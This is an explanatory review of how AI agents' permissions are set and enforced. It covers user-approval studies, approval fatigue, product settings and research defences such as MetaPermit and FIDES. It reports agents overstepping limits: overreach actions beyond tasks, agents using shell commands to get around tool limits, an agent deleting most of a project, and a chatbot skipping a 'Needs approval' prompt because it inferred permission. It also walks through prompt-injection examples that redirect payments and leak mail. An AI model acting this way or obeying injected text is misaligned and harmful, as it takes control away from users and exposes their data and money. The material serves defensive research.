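### Why did people with rules approve more?

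People with their own rules approved 66.8% of the overreach actions they saw in prompts, compared with 46.1% under model review and 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. Approval fatigue doesn't explain this, because the group with the most prompts approved the smallest share and the whole study took only about 11 minutes.

The approval rates aren't fully comparable, because people with their own rules saw prompts only where they had chosen "ask". Those who chose "never" for a category might have refused its prompts too, so leaving them out would raise the group's approval rate. This can't account for the whole gap, because the 133 manual approvals are still 54.3% of all 245 overreach actions, well above 40.3%.

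Recruitment could also have skewed the result, because Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more for the own-rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. In the initial random sample of 94 people, the own-rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the approve-everything group and 19.0 points less than the model-review group. The later recruits therefore didn't create the result, though the initial own-rules group had only 16 people.

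Yan didn't collect people's reasons, so the study can't show why they approved more. People who choose "Ask me first" may feel that they have already been careful. The conditions also differed in when people made decisions and how much each decision covered, so the result applies to each of the three designs as a whole and doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless. No real money or data was at stake, and people might look more closely at a request to read their own bank records.

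The model-review group shows more clearly how asking users can let through actions that a block would have stopped. The model flagged all seven overreach actions, but people then approved almost half of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, but it would also have stopped the airport ride and two harmless deletions that the day's goals required.

All three groups reported having a lot of control over the assistant, including the group that stopped the least overreach. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, similarly found that participants' confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied considerably. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. A user's sense of control is therefore weak evidence that her confirmations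 protect her.

### Were the approved extras harmful?

An action can go beyond the task without doing any harm, and Yan's seven overreach actions vary a good deal in this respect:

| Overreach action | Approve everything | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
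| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |

The figures are the share of people who approved the action when they saw a prompt for it. Most people approved the call to the airport, which seems harmless. But that call doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because without it the approval rates are 32.4%, 39.8% and 60.7%, and the gap between the first and last groups is slightly wider.

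Some of the other approvals may also have been informed consent. A traveller who hadn't thought of insurance might welcome the offer, and if she accepts, the assistant has her permission. The permanent deletion and the reading of private messages are harder to dismiss, because a user can't undo either.

At the end of the study, Yan asked participants to mark each action that had run as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". The paper doesn't report their answers, which would bear directly on this question. It does report that in the own-rules group, people approved 24 of the 56 prompts that concerned a kind of overreach they had earlier said the assistant should never do. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or not thought about the request for long.

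*OverAct* (2026) studies agents that make more tool calls than a request needs. Annotators judged whether they would have wanted extra calls from 100 episodes if they had made the requests themselves. They rated 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted, and the unwanted share was highest when the request was precise. These figures are only a rough guide because the annotators were not the actual users. They still suggest that counting every approved extra call as a failure overstates the harm, even though most extra calls are unwanted.

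### Approval fatigue

Studying fatigue requires people who see many more prompts than Yan's participants did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

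Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous prompt appeared. If people who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth, part of the decline could come from a change in who was being tested. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. The comparison used clearly dangerous commands, and Anthropic published the results to support making the model reviewer the default. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic acknowledged there that switching to the reviewer could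 be a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. That rate alone doesn't show that they approve prompts out of fatigue, since most commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans. Plans may be easier to judge because each covers a whole piece of work and they appear less often than prompts for single commands.

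Dangerous requests were also much rarer for Anthropic's testers than in the other experiments. Each tester saw one dangerous command in a session, and 86.4% approved it. In Yan's approve-everything group, seven of the 18 requests were overreach, and people approved 40.3% of those. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were unsafe, and people approved 24.2% to 55.0% of those, depending on the screen. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the pattern fits those researchers' concern that people approve requests out of habit.

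Attention may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

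Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable. They interpret the drop in comments as a sign that reviewers were also checking less. Reviewing code takes longer than answering a permission prompt, so the rate of decline may be different for a mail assistant.

Practitioners report some of the same behaviour. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 people in their survey about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think the last one is probably too low.

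Fatigue also affects how a product should use past approvals. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the software could offer an allow rule for that person. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a preference. Asking the user to confirm the new rule helps, but a tired user may approve that too, and the rule would then apply to later messages as well.

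### When users turn the prompts off

Reports of real damage show another way ask rules can fail. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports comprise 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. The title refers to "YOLO mode", in which an agent runs without asking for permission.

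The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, for example by turning on YOLO mode. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

In the larger group, people weren't reading prompts at all. Experiments that measure how people answer each request miss this, because participants can't switch the requests off. In real use, people may switch off an ask rule that interrupts too often, and it would then have no effect on any call.

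Broad allow rules can have a similar effect. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program to run, which in practice permits almost any action.

Block rules failed too, often because the agent could reach the same result another way, as in Kodathala's tests. In 77 reports, an agent could use shell commands to get around limits on its built-in tools. Zhong and colleagues also link 130 reports to policies that were so rigid that they either allowed too much or obstructed legitimate work. One person turned off deletion protection so an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

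These counts show how protections fail but not how often, because people post about an agent that deleted their files but seldom about a confirmation prompt that prevented it. Shell commands are also harder to judge than most mailbox actions, where the prompt can show the recipient and the text.

Zhong and colleagues propose asking less often and making more actions reversible. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together, and asks during the task only about access to sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. A mail assistant could similarly move newsletters to the trash and show the user a list at the end of the day. This wouldn't work for messages to clients, which the user can't unsend.

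### What would precise block rules change?

Yan's participants could choose only one outcome for each broad category. Three of the four categories contained both necessary actions and overreach, so a "never" rule could stop useful work. The ten "never" rules for private information blocked 20 overreach actions and no necessary ones. The other six "never" rules blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 necessary ones.

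A rule with a narrower condition could have separated many of these actions:

| Category | Necessary actions | Overreach | A condition that could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend money | $35 airport ride | $12 insurance, $25 lounge pass | The seller |
| Send or publish | Messages to a dinner host, a roommate and a colleague | Public post, call to the airport | Whether the recipient is a known contact |
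| Delete | Promotional email, duplicate itinerary | Old work timesheet | Whether the item is a work record |
| Private information | None | Bank transactions, private messages | None needed |

A spending limit would not have worked, because the necessary purchase cost more than either unwanted one. The other conditions are easy to find once you know everything that happened that day, but Yan's participants set their rules without knowing what the assistant would try to do. So the study doesn't show whether people would think of such conditions in advance, or how much useful work their rules would block by mistake.

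Some evidence suggests that broad categories pushed people towards ask rules. Before the simulation, participants answered questions about two examples from each category. In 66 cases, people in the own-rules group gave different answers to the two examples, and they then chose an ask rule for 53 of those categories. Ask is a reasonable choice when a single rule has to cover both messages a person wants to allow and messages they want to forbid.

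Broad categories are only part of the explanation. Some people also seem to want to decide each time, and more precise rules wouldn't necessarily change that. In another 52 cases, the person had answered "ask" to both examples. No necessary action involved private information, but 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask" for that category and only 10 chose "never".

Practitioners described firmer limits in Salerno and colleagues' survey, where 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information. More than half also wanted finer control over permissions or resources. One respondent wanted to restrict agents to selected folders and tools to avoid watching them all the time. The 24 approvals in Yan's study suggest that saying "never" in a survey is easier than refusing access when an agent needs it to finish a job. A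 block rule would enforce people's earlier answer unless they changed the rule.

None of these studies gave people a rule such as "never open mail labelled Legal" and measured what it prevented over weeks of use, so the low blocking rate in Yan's own-rules group is not evidence against such a rule. The mailbox owner's Legal rule would hold even if she approved every prompt without reading it. Her rule to ask before sending outside the company works only if she reads the prompts carefully, and if she writes to clients many times a day, nearly every request will be one she should approve.

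## Who writes the rules, and what can they set in current products?

A user, an administrator, a developer or a language model can write an agent's rules, but consumer products limit what users can write. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five products in May and June 2026. Users could mostly only allow a whole kind of action, block it or approve it each time. None of the five products let them add a condition such as "only mail labelled Projects".

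A language model can do part of the work by predicting what the user would choose, sorting tools into categories she understands, or describing each call so that a fixed policy can be applied to it. Researchers have tested all three methods, and each makes too many mistakes to be the only protection for something like Legal mail.

### Four authors and their mistakes

In the running example, only the user knows which mail she wants to keep from her assistant. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) gives a similar case, in which someone asks an email agent to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user can tell which.

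An administrator knows the company's obligations and can apply one rule to everybody, but that rule may suit few people. Michael and Roesner imagine a product that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. A traveller who books through a small specialist service can't use it, and someone who never wants to share her passport details gets too little protection. Sometimes the user shouldn't write the rules, though. A customer-service agent deals with many people whose goals conflict, and a dishonest customer who could set its permissions might use it against the others.

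A developer knows what each tool does and can write the lookups that a condition needs, but a mistake in the developer's rules affects every user, and few users could detect it. A model can write rules for a new task in seconds. However, it may answer the same question differently the next time, and text in a stranger's email may influence it.

| Author | What the author knows best | Typical mistake | How it might look in the mailbox |
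|---|---|---|---|
| User | Her own wishes and contacts | Shares too much, or leaves every decision for later | She chooses "ask" for reading mail, then approves a Legal thread |
| Administrator | Company policy | Writes one rule for people with different needs | The company blocks all outside mail, including mail to clients |
| Developer | What the tools do | Overlooks a tool or one of its effects | The label check covers get_thread but not a new tool for forwarding |
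| Model | What a request probably means | Answers inconsistently | It treats "the delivery team" as colleagues today and as outsiders tomorrow |

Users often leave decisions for later, as most people did in Yan's user study.

### How well do users judge what to share?

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about which data the assistant could share with a tool. The choices were to always share it, share it this once, withhold it this once, or never share it. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

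No participant shared exactly what the tasks required, and only 18.7% made the appropriate choice for at least 90% of the data types they saw. Oversharing was more common than withholding too much. People were more careful with sensitive data. They withheld a needed social security number in about 46% of cases, but shared an unneeded Slack workspace name in 89%.

Participants made many of these mistakes because they didn't know what the task required. They refused to share unnecessary data 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary, but shared it 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed that it was necessary. A settings screen that explained why a tool requests each piece of data might therefore help, as long as the explanation didn't come from the tool.

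"Oversharing" here means sharing more than the researchers thought the task needed. Some participants may not have minded sharing the name of a workspace, especially an imaginary one.

### What research systems offer

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let permissions differ from one user to the next. They first sorted the systems by how the user states her rules:

| What the user does | Number of systems |
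|---|---|
| Nothing, because a model predicts the rules | 5 |
| Writes in ordinary language | 6 |
| Labels information as private or public | 3 |
| Chooses from a fixed list, such as always, once or never | 5 |
| Writes structured rules with conditions | 2 |
| Writes anything she likes, including program code | 1 |

The numbers add up to 22 because AC4A, the system that attaches permissions to resources, is counted twice, as it accepts both ordinary language and choices from a list. The running example needs structured rules, code, or ordinary language that a model translates correctly.

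The survey also classifies how each system turns the user's input into rules and how it enforces them. Progent shows why these questions are separate from who writes the rules. Michael and Roesner list it among the systems whose users write structured rules, while a later paper groups it with systems that rely on a model for authorization. Progent can work either way because its rule language is the same whether a person or a model writes the rules.

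Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the systems. Twelve systems require little effort from the user, eleven express rules in a formal language that software can check, and twelve enforce rules deterministically, meaning the same call under the same rules always gets the same decision. They conclude that no system fully combines all three.

That conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because the survey lists one system, FORGE, under all three headings. FORGE's users write policies in ordinary language, a model translates them into structured rules, and ordinary code enforces the rules. Michael and Roesner name AC4A and Prudentia as the closest to combining all three, but don't explain why they leave out FORGE. The combination is at least rare, and it doesn't guarantee that the rules match the user's wishes, since a model can translate a user's sentence into a rule that is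 formally valid but wrong.

Sharma and Grossman's AC4A addresses this risk by letting the user check the translation before it takes effect. She might type "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule". A model turns this into a formal permission, which she can then correct. The check works only if she can read the formal version, and the paper doesn't measure how often people notice errors.

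Users also need to be able to change permissions they have granted, but only six of the 21 systems clearly let them edit or withdraw one later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Withdrawing a permission may not end the access. If a user grants AC4A's agent access to her October calendar and later to the whole year, both permissions can remain in force. Deleting the October permission then changes nothing, because the one for the year still covers October. Sharma and Grossman leave it to the user to manage such overlaps.

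### What people can set in products

For the product tests, Michael and Roesner connected the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots to a Gmail account made for the experiment. They asked each to draft and send an email, repeated the task under every available setting, then withdrew access and tried again. They also tested ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, and two agents that work on the user's own computer, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex.

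| Product, May to June 2026 | What the user could set | What the choice covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | One kind of action, such as creating a draft |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Nothing in advance; she approved each action | That action |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | |
| Claude Cowork | Permission to read or delete files in a folder | The folder, for that session |
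| Codex | Her own approval or a model's review | Every tool in the session |

Only Claude let the user set standing outcomes for different actions in her mailbox. The three outcomes were the same as in the running example, but she couldn't attach conditions to them. If she chose "Always allow" for reading threads, Claude could open both Legal and project mail, and if she chose "Blocked", it could open neither. If she chose "Needs approval" for sending, she would see a prompt for every message, whether it was to a colleague or a client.

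Michael and Roesner found no way to approve an action in advance in ChatGPT's chat mode, so a user who was happy for the assistant to write to her colleagues still had to confirm every message. They found no permissions to set in agent mode, and the agent opened Gmail freely.

### When "Needs approval" didn't ask

The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though Michael and Roesner had set that action to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July 2026. Their paper doesn't mention a reply or a fix.

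The log is good evidence that the setting didn't always produce a prompt. Michael and Roesner infer that a model was reviewing the calls behind the scenes. That is plausible, but Claude's code is closed, and a chatbot's account of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of how the software around it works. The call they describe created a draft but didn't send it, and someone who had just asked for a draft might be glad to skip the prompt. But she couldn't insist on a prompt, because the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked". If software can skip an ask rule whenever a request seems to imply consent, the rule doesn't guarantee that a person sees the call.

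Codex also offered review by a model, but as a visible setting that was off by default. Users couldn't turn it on for one tool and leave it off for another. In ChatGPT, a hidden check made the agent stricter. The agent cited OpenAI's safety checks when it refused to send an email whose text resembled a prompt injection, even though the user had asked for that exact text.

A new Claude Cowork session started without the folder permissions of earlier sessions, but users could reopen an old session from the app's history, and it kept its permissions. Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke those permissions inside the app. As far as they could tell, users would have to use the operating system's controls or uninstall the app.

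These products change often, so a setting may now behave differently from how it is described here. A user can test a setting before relying on it by making a harmless request, such as asking for a draft message to herself.

### Could any product express the running example?

None of the five products could express it when Michael and Roesner tested them. Claude Code comes closer. According to Yan, its rules can cover tools, commands, file paths, internet domains, MCP servers and selected inputs, and an organisation can manage policies centrally. It can also run the user's own scripts, called hooks, at set points.

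An ask rule can cover the user's messages to outside addresses if it can test the recipient field of her mail tool. The Legal label isn't in the tool call, so she would need a hook that looks it up and blocks the call if the label is there. This hook is a small rules layer that somebody would have to write and maintain, and most people who use a mail assistant couldn't do that themselves.

Yan describes Codex as having fixed policies and a sandbox as well as approval modes. Michael and Roesner began their tests from each product's menus, so they may have missed rules set in a configuration file. A sandbox still wouldn't help with the mailbox, because it doesn't use mail labels.

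With Claude's settings as of June, she could come closest by blocking any tool that changes labels and requiring approval for reading and sending. She would then have to confirm every thread and check for the Legal label herself, if the approval prompt showed it.

### Predicting the user's choices

Wu and colleagues used their participants' answers to build a model that predicts what each person would choose. In this model, OpenAI's o3-mini receives a description of the person, including age, attitude to privacy and earlier decisions. A recommendation algorithm, like those online shops use, finds people who decided similarly and passes their likely answers to o3-mini.

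The combined model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. When the person had chosen "never share", it would still have shared the data 15.2% of the time. With a strict confidence threshold, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

The overall figure looks better than it is because people had agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so a program that always answered "share" would have been right 69.3% of the time. Without any of a person's earlier decisions, the model was right 66.9% of the time, although it made far fewer unwanted disclosures than such a program would. Adding the person's answers to between one and four earlier requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%, so most of its value came from those answers.

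The test also left out the decisions that people found hardest to settle, because Wu and colleagues used only the answers "always share" and "never share". When the data was necessary for the task, participants gave those answers in fewer than half of cases and otherwise decided only for that occasion. So the model never had to predict when a person would want the assistant to ask, as the mailbox owner does for messages to clients.

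A model that copies people's choices will also copy their mistakes. If a user habitually shares more than a task needs, the model scores well by oversharing on her behalf. If she approved requests because she was tired, which Salerno and colleagues warn can happen, the model learns those approvals as preferences. Predictions were least reliable for people whose decisions varied between subjects. The model was right only 49% of the time for one person who shared freely about travel and health but refused in finance and shopping. The mailbox owner's decisions also vary by subject, since she is relaxed about project mail and strict about Legal.

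Prediction may be more useful for suggesting a rule than for applying one. The layer could propose "always allow mail to Ariel" and let the user decide. Brigham and colleagues built Janus to compare ways of dividing this work between the user and a model. It runs six permission assistants through three scenarios with three simulated users. User input improved privacy and security considerably, and help from a model could reduce the mental effort of deciding. No assistant was best in every scenario.

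One assistant in Janus turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, the simulations showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. For example, a user who approves sending Dana a delivery schedule hasn't necessarily agreed to let her have every project file. Because the users were simulated, Janus shows how the designs perform if people behave in certain ways, but not how often people behave in those ways.

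### Sorting tools into plain categories

Yan gave a model the narrower task of identifying which tools have consequences a user recognises, such as spending money or deleting something. The user sets the rules for those consequences, so one rule about deletion can cover delete_thread, remove_file and deletion tools with other names in other services.

The classifier is part of an MCP proxy. When the proxy discovers a tool, Claude Sonnet 5 uses the tool's name, description and list of arguments to label what it does, how sensitive the data is and whether it affects other people. The proxy stores these labels and applies the user's rules when the agent calls the tool. If several rules match, the strictest one wins.

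To test this, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and chose 120 of them, including many that were ambiguous or could do serious harm. Three people labelled each one independently. Yan then compared four ways of assigning the labels for what a tool does:

| Method | All labels match people's | Main action matches |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords in the name and description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
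| OAuth-style scopes | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Labels of the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The model had an advantage on 20 of the 120 tools, because Yan had used them to refine its instructions. On the other 100, it matched all the labels 69.0% of the time and the main action 90.0% of the time.

For the scope method, Yan sorted the tools into three broad levels (read, write and admin) and gave each tool the labels of its level. This is coarser than a real catalogue such as Google's. The low score for exact matches still illustrates why broad permissions make poor categories for rules. Sending a message and deleting one can both count as writing, but a user may well want different rules for them.

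Yan also simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. Because of the classifier's mistakes, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have left alone. Sending the classifier's least confident answers to the user reduced the share wrongly let through to 11%, but produced unnecessary prompts for 7% of tools. This helped only a little because only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

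The classifier was also inconsistent. Yan had it label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five received different labels for what they do. Ten clear tools received the same labels every time. Storing the first label keeps a tool's treatment stable, but a wrong label stays in place until someone corrects it. An administrator could reduce the problem by checking the stored labels once, which is far less work than checking every call.

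Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. All the test tools had ordinary descriptions, but a malicious server could describe a tool misleadingly or hide instructions for the classifier in its description. The classifier also labels only the tool and doesn't receive the arguments of a call, so it can recognise that send_message sends mail but can't distinguish a message to Ariel from one to Dana.

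### MetaPermit: the model describes and a fixed policy decides

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, have a model examine every call, including its arguments, but don't let it choose the outcome. It answers five questions from fixed lists:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action, or only a conversation? | Action, conversation |
| Is her goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
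| Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data? | High risk, low risk |
| Does the tool serve her goal? | Directly, as a prerequisite, as support, no |
| Does her request justify the arguments? | Yes, no |

A developer writes an ordered list of rules about the answers, and the first rule that matches allows or blocks the call. If no rule matches, the policy blocks the call. There are only 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 possible sets of answers, so an administrator could read through every decision the policy can make.

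In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. A transaction from an attacker, Eve, contains an instruction to send her the money, and the agent tries to. According to the model's output, Alice wants an action, her goal is clear and a transfer serves it, but nothing in her request justifies Eve as the recipient. The policy blocks the transfer and gives the agent the reason, and the agent then pays Bob. An ordinary rule could do the same with a list of approved payees, but someone would have to keep the list up to date.

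The model answers the first two questions from the user's request alone, so an attacker's text can't affect those answers. For the other three, its input also includes the proposed call, whose arguments an attacker may have influenced.

Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer set of more open-ended tasks. Each run included a prompt injection:

| Model running the agent | Attacks that succeeded, without and with MetaPermit | Tasks completed, without and with MetaPermit |
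|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 26.5%, 0.0% | 62.4%, 50.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.9%, 0.1% | 62.8%, 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.0%, 1.5% | 45.6%, 31.9% |

The 0.1% for MiniMax comes from six cases in which the benchmark found the attacker's text in the model's reasoning, but no malicious call ran. With the smallest model, some attacks still succeeded.

Most of the loss in completed tasks came from AgentDyn. On its three groups of tasks, completion with the larger Qwen model fell from 45–69% to 9–19%. On AgentDojo, completion with MiniMax fell only from 72.0% to 69.4%, but this smaller loss may overstate how well the design works, because Ma and colleagues had derived the five questions from AgentDojo's tasks. AgentDyn also includes outside instructions that the agent should follow, and a call based on one can look unjustified by the user's request. A mail assistant would often face this, for example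 when a client's email asks for a particular document.

A fixed policy made the decisions only somewhat more consistent. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 calls 20 times each. MetaPermit gave the same verdict in all 20 runs for 42% of the calls, compared with 32% for a model that chose "allow" or "deny" directly. The full set of model answers behind MetaPermit's verdicts stayed the same for only 6% of the calls, so the policy removed some of the variation.

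As published, MetaPermit also can't express the user's standing rules. If she asks for a summary of all her unread mail, opening a thread labeled Legal serves that goal and her request seems to justify it, so the policy would probably allow the call. Ma and colleagues designed the list of questions to be extended, and a developer could add one about the label. The answer should come from a Gmail lookup, which is more reliable than a model's guess.

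## How well do rules on single calls hold when an agent is hijacked?

A rule on a single call still works after a prompt injection has taken over the model, as long as the call reaches the rules layer. Such rules don't help when they allow each call but the calls together cause harm. Researchers have tried to prevent this by tracking who may read each piece of data, and by limiting how much an agent does over a whole task. Both methods need preparation, and the first can block a lot of legitimate work.

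### One decision, four sets of permissions

Most tests of agent security report an attack success rate, the share of runs in which the attacker succeeds. The rate can be low because the model ignored the injected instruction, the permissions stopped the call, or the tool failed for an unrelated reason. Chance also affects comparisons between two sets of permissions, because the model starts afresh in each run and may try to delete a file in one but only read it in the other.

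Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, removes the luck by replaying one decision:

1. The model receives a task and fetches some content that contains an injected instruction.
2. The model reads the content and proposes its next call.
3. The test software freezes that call and submits it under four sets of permissions, restoring the data to the same state each time.

One of the four sets is a broad token with no limit on actions or resources. The other three permit only the actions and resources the task needs. One of these three also requires proof that the caller holds a secret key, and another leaves the decision to a separate program.

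This test counts a proposed call as harmful if it goes beyond the task's permissions and the service carries it out. Replay keeps the first condition the same for all four sets, so any difference in harm must come from the permissions.

The test ran five small open models through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. After reading the injected content, the models proposed 2,054 calls outside their permissions. Of these, 1,649 ran with the broad token, and none ran with any of the narrower permission sets. The other 405 failed even with the broad token, in one case because the model named a calendar that didn't exist. A test of the narrow permissions alone could have credited them with stopping those calls too.

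In one mail scenario, the user asked the agent to search the projects mailbox and not to send anything. The retrieved text contained an instruction to send the message to an attacker, and the model tried to do so. The broad token allowed this, but the narrower permissions blocked it, and the model went back to searching. In another scenario, a model that was supposed to read inventory.csv tried to read payroll.csv. An ordinary scope for reading files would have permitted both, so the permission has to name the file.

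Hagverdiyev notes that zero is the expected result when code correctly enforces a fixed list. The more informative figure is how much the broad token let through, which was 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions, depending on the model. The narrower permissions refused none of the 2,463 permitted calls the models proposed. However, Hagverdiyev wrote each list to fit its task, and a user's standing rules won't fit as closely. The study also didn't check whether the agents' final answers were correct.

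Two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3, proposed no call outside their permissions in 487 valid decisions, so the permissions had nothing to stop. An earlier pilot exposed a limit of the method when an agent made the same legitimate payment twice and the fixed permissions allowed it both times.

### Two permitted calls, one leak

Suppose Ariel tells Maria, the mailbox owner, in a Projects thread that the company will probably end Ben's contract when the project finishes. A supplier's email contains hidden text telling any AI assistant to send Ben the latest project news. The assistant then makes two calls:

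| Call | What the rule tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Open Ariel's thread | The thread has the label Projects and not Legal | Allow |
| Send Ben a summary | Ben's address is inside the company | Allow |

Ben learns about his contract from the assistant, although the layer applied both rules correctly. This could also happen without an attacker if Maria asked the assistant to update Ben and forgot what Ariel had written.

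When the layer checks the second call, it has Ben's address and the text of the message. It should allow a message to Ben about delivery dates, so the decision should depend on where the text came from, which the call doesn't include. Searching outgoing mail for copied sentences wouldn't solve the problem, because a model can paraphrase the news.

Maria could tighten either rule, but blocking project mail would remove the assistant's main use, and confirming every message to a colleague would mean approving many harmless ones. A check against the task, as in PAuth, would at least prompt her to confirm a message she hadn't requested.

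The recipient can also be a group. In South's example, a chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a chat channel using her access, which includes salary data that others in the channel aren't allowed to see. In October 2025, South found no standard way for an agent to respect the permissions that everyone in a channel shares. Rules based on the attributes of people and data can help, though South warns that they are complex to implement.

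The agent should post data to a channel only if everyone in the channel may read it. To check this, the layer has to look up the channel's current members, as it would for a company mailing list. It also has to know who may read an answer the model has just written, and no service has a record of that.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control works out *S* by labeling each piece of data that a tool returns. Anything the agent makes from the data inherits the label, and software checks the label before each call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents in a Microsoft research system called FIDES. FIDES labels record who may read the data (secrecy) and whether an outsider could have written it (trust).

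An information-flow label passes from a message to any summary, email or file that the assistant makes from it, whereas a Gmail label stays on the one message. The layer could still use Gmail labels to help set information-flow labels. For example, it could treat everything labelled Legal as readable only by Maria and her lawyer.

When an agent combines two sources with permitted readers *S*₁ and *S*₂, only people in both sets (*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂) may read the result. Suppose the finance chief and the head of personnel may read the salary file, and the finance chief and the sales team may read a sales report. Only the finance chief may then read an answer based on both. If either source is untrusted, the result is too. Hossain and colleagues' approval screen tracks a file's sources in the same way.

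FIDES then applies two main rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the call.
- The agent may send data to someone only if the data's label lists that person as a reader.

The second rule stops the message to Ben. FIDES can infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, so only Ariel and Maria would be allowed to read Ariel's thread and the summary. But the rule would also stop the assistant from telling Ben a harmless delivery date from the same thread, because labels of this kind don't show which sentence the model used.

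They can also miss what a person infers from the agent's behaviour. If Maria told the assistant to invite Ben to a meeting only if his contract was ending, the invitation would reveal that it was. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that closing it would mean blocking almost any visible action after the agent had read something secret.

### FIDES: working with text the model hasn't read

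The first rule causes trouble as soon as an agent reads its mail. One message from a stranger makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the agent can then do nothing consequential. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls. That model receives a placeholder and works with it:

```
read_emails(number=3)                       → #emails
query_llm("Summarize these", #emails)       → #summary
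send_message(to="Ariel", message=#summary)
```

A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary. A malicious email might cause this model to write a bad summary, but the model can't change the recipient or make another call. If the main model needs information about the emails, it can send the second model a question with a restricted answer, such as whether any of them requests a meeting, because a yes or no leaves little room for a prompt injection.

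Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They corrected the benchmark's counts by hand, because it had recorded some blocked or harmless actions as successful attacks:

| Agent | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 152 |
| FIDES with placeholders, no rules | 21 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 0 |
| FIDES with placeholders and rules | 0 |

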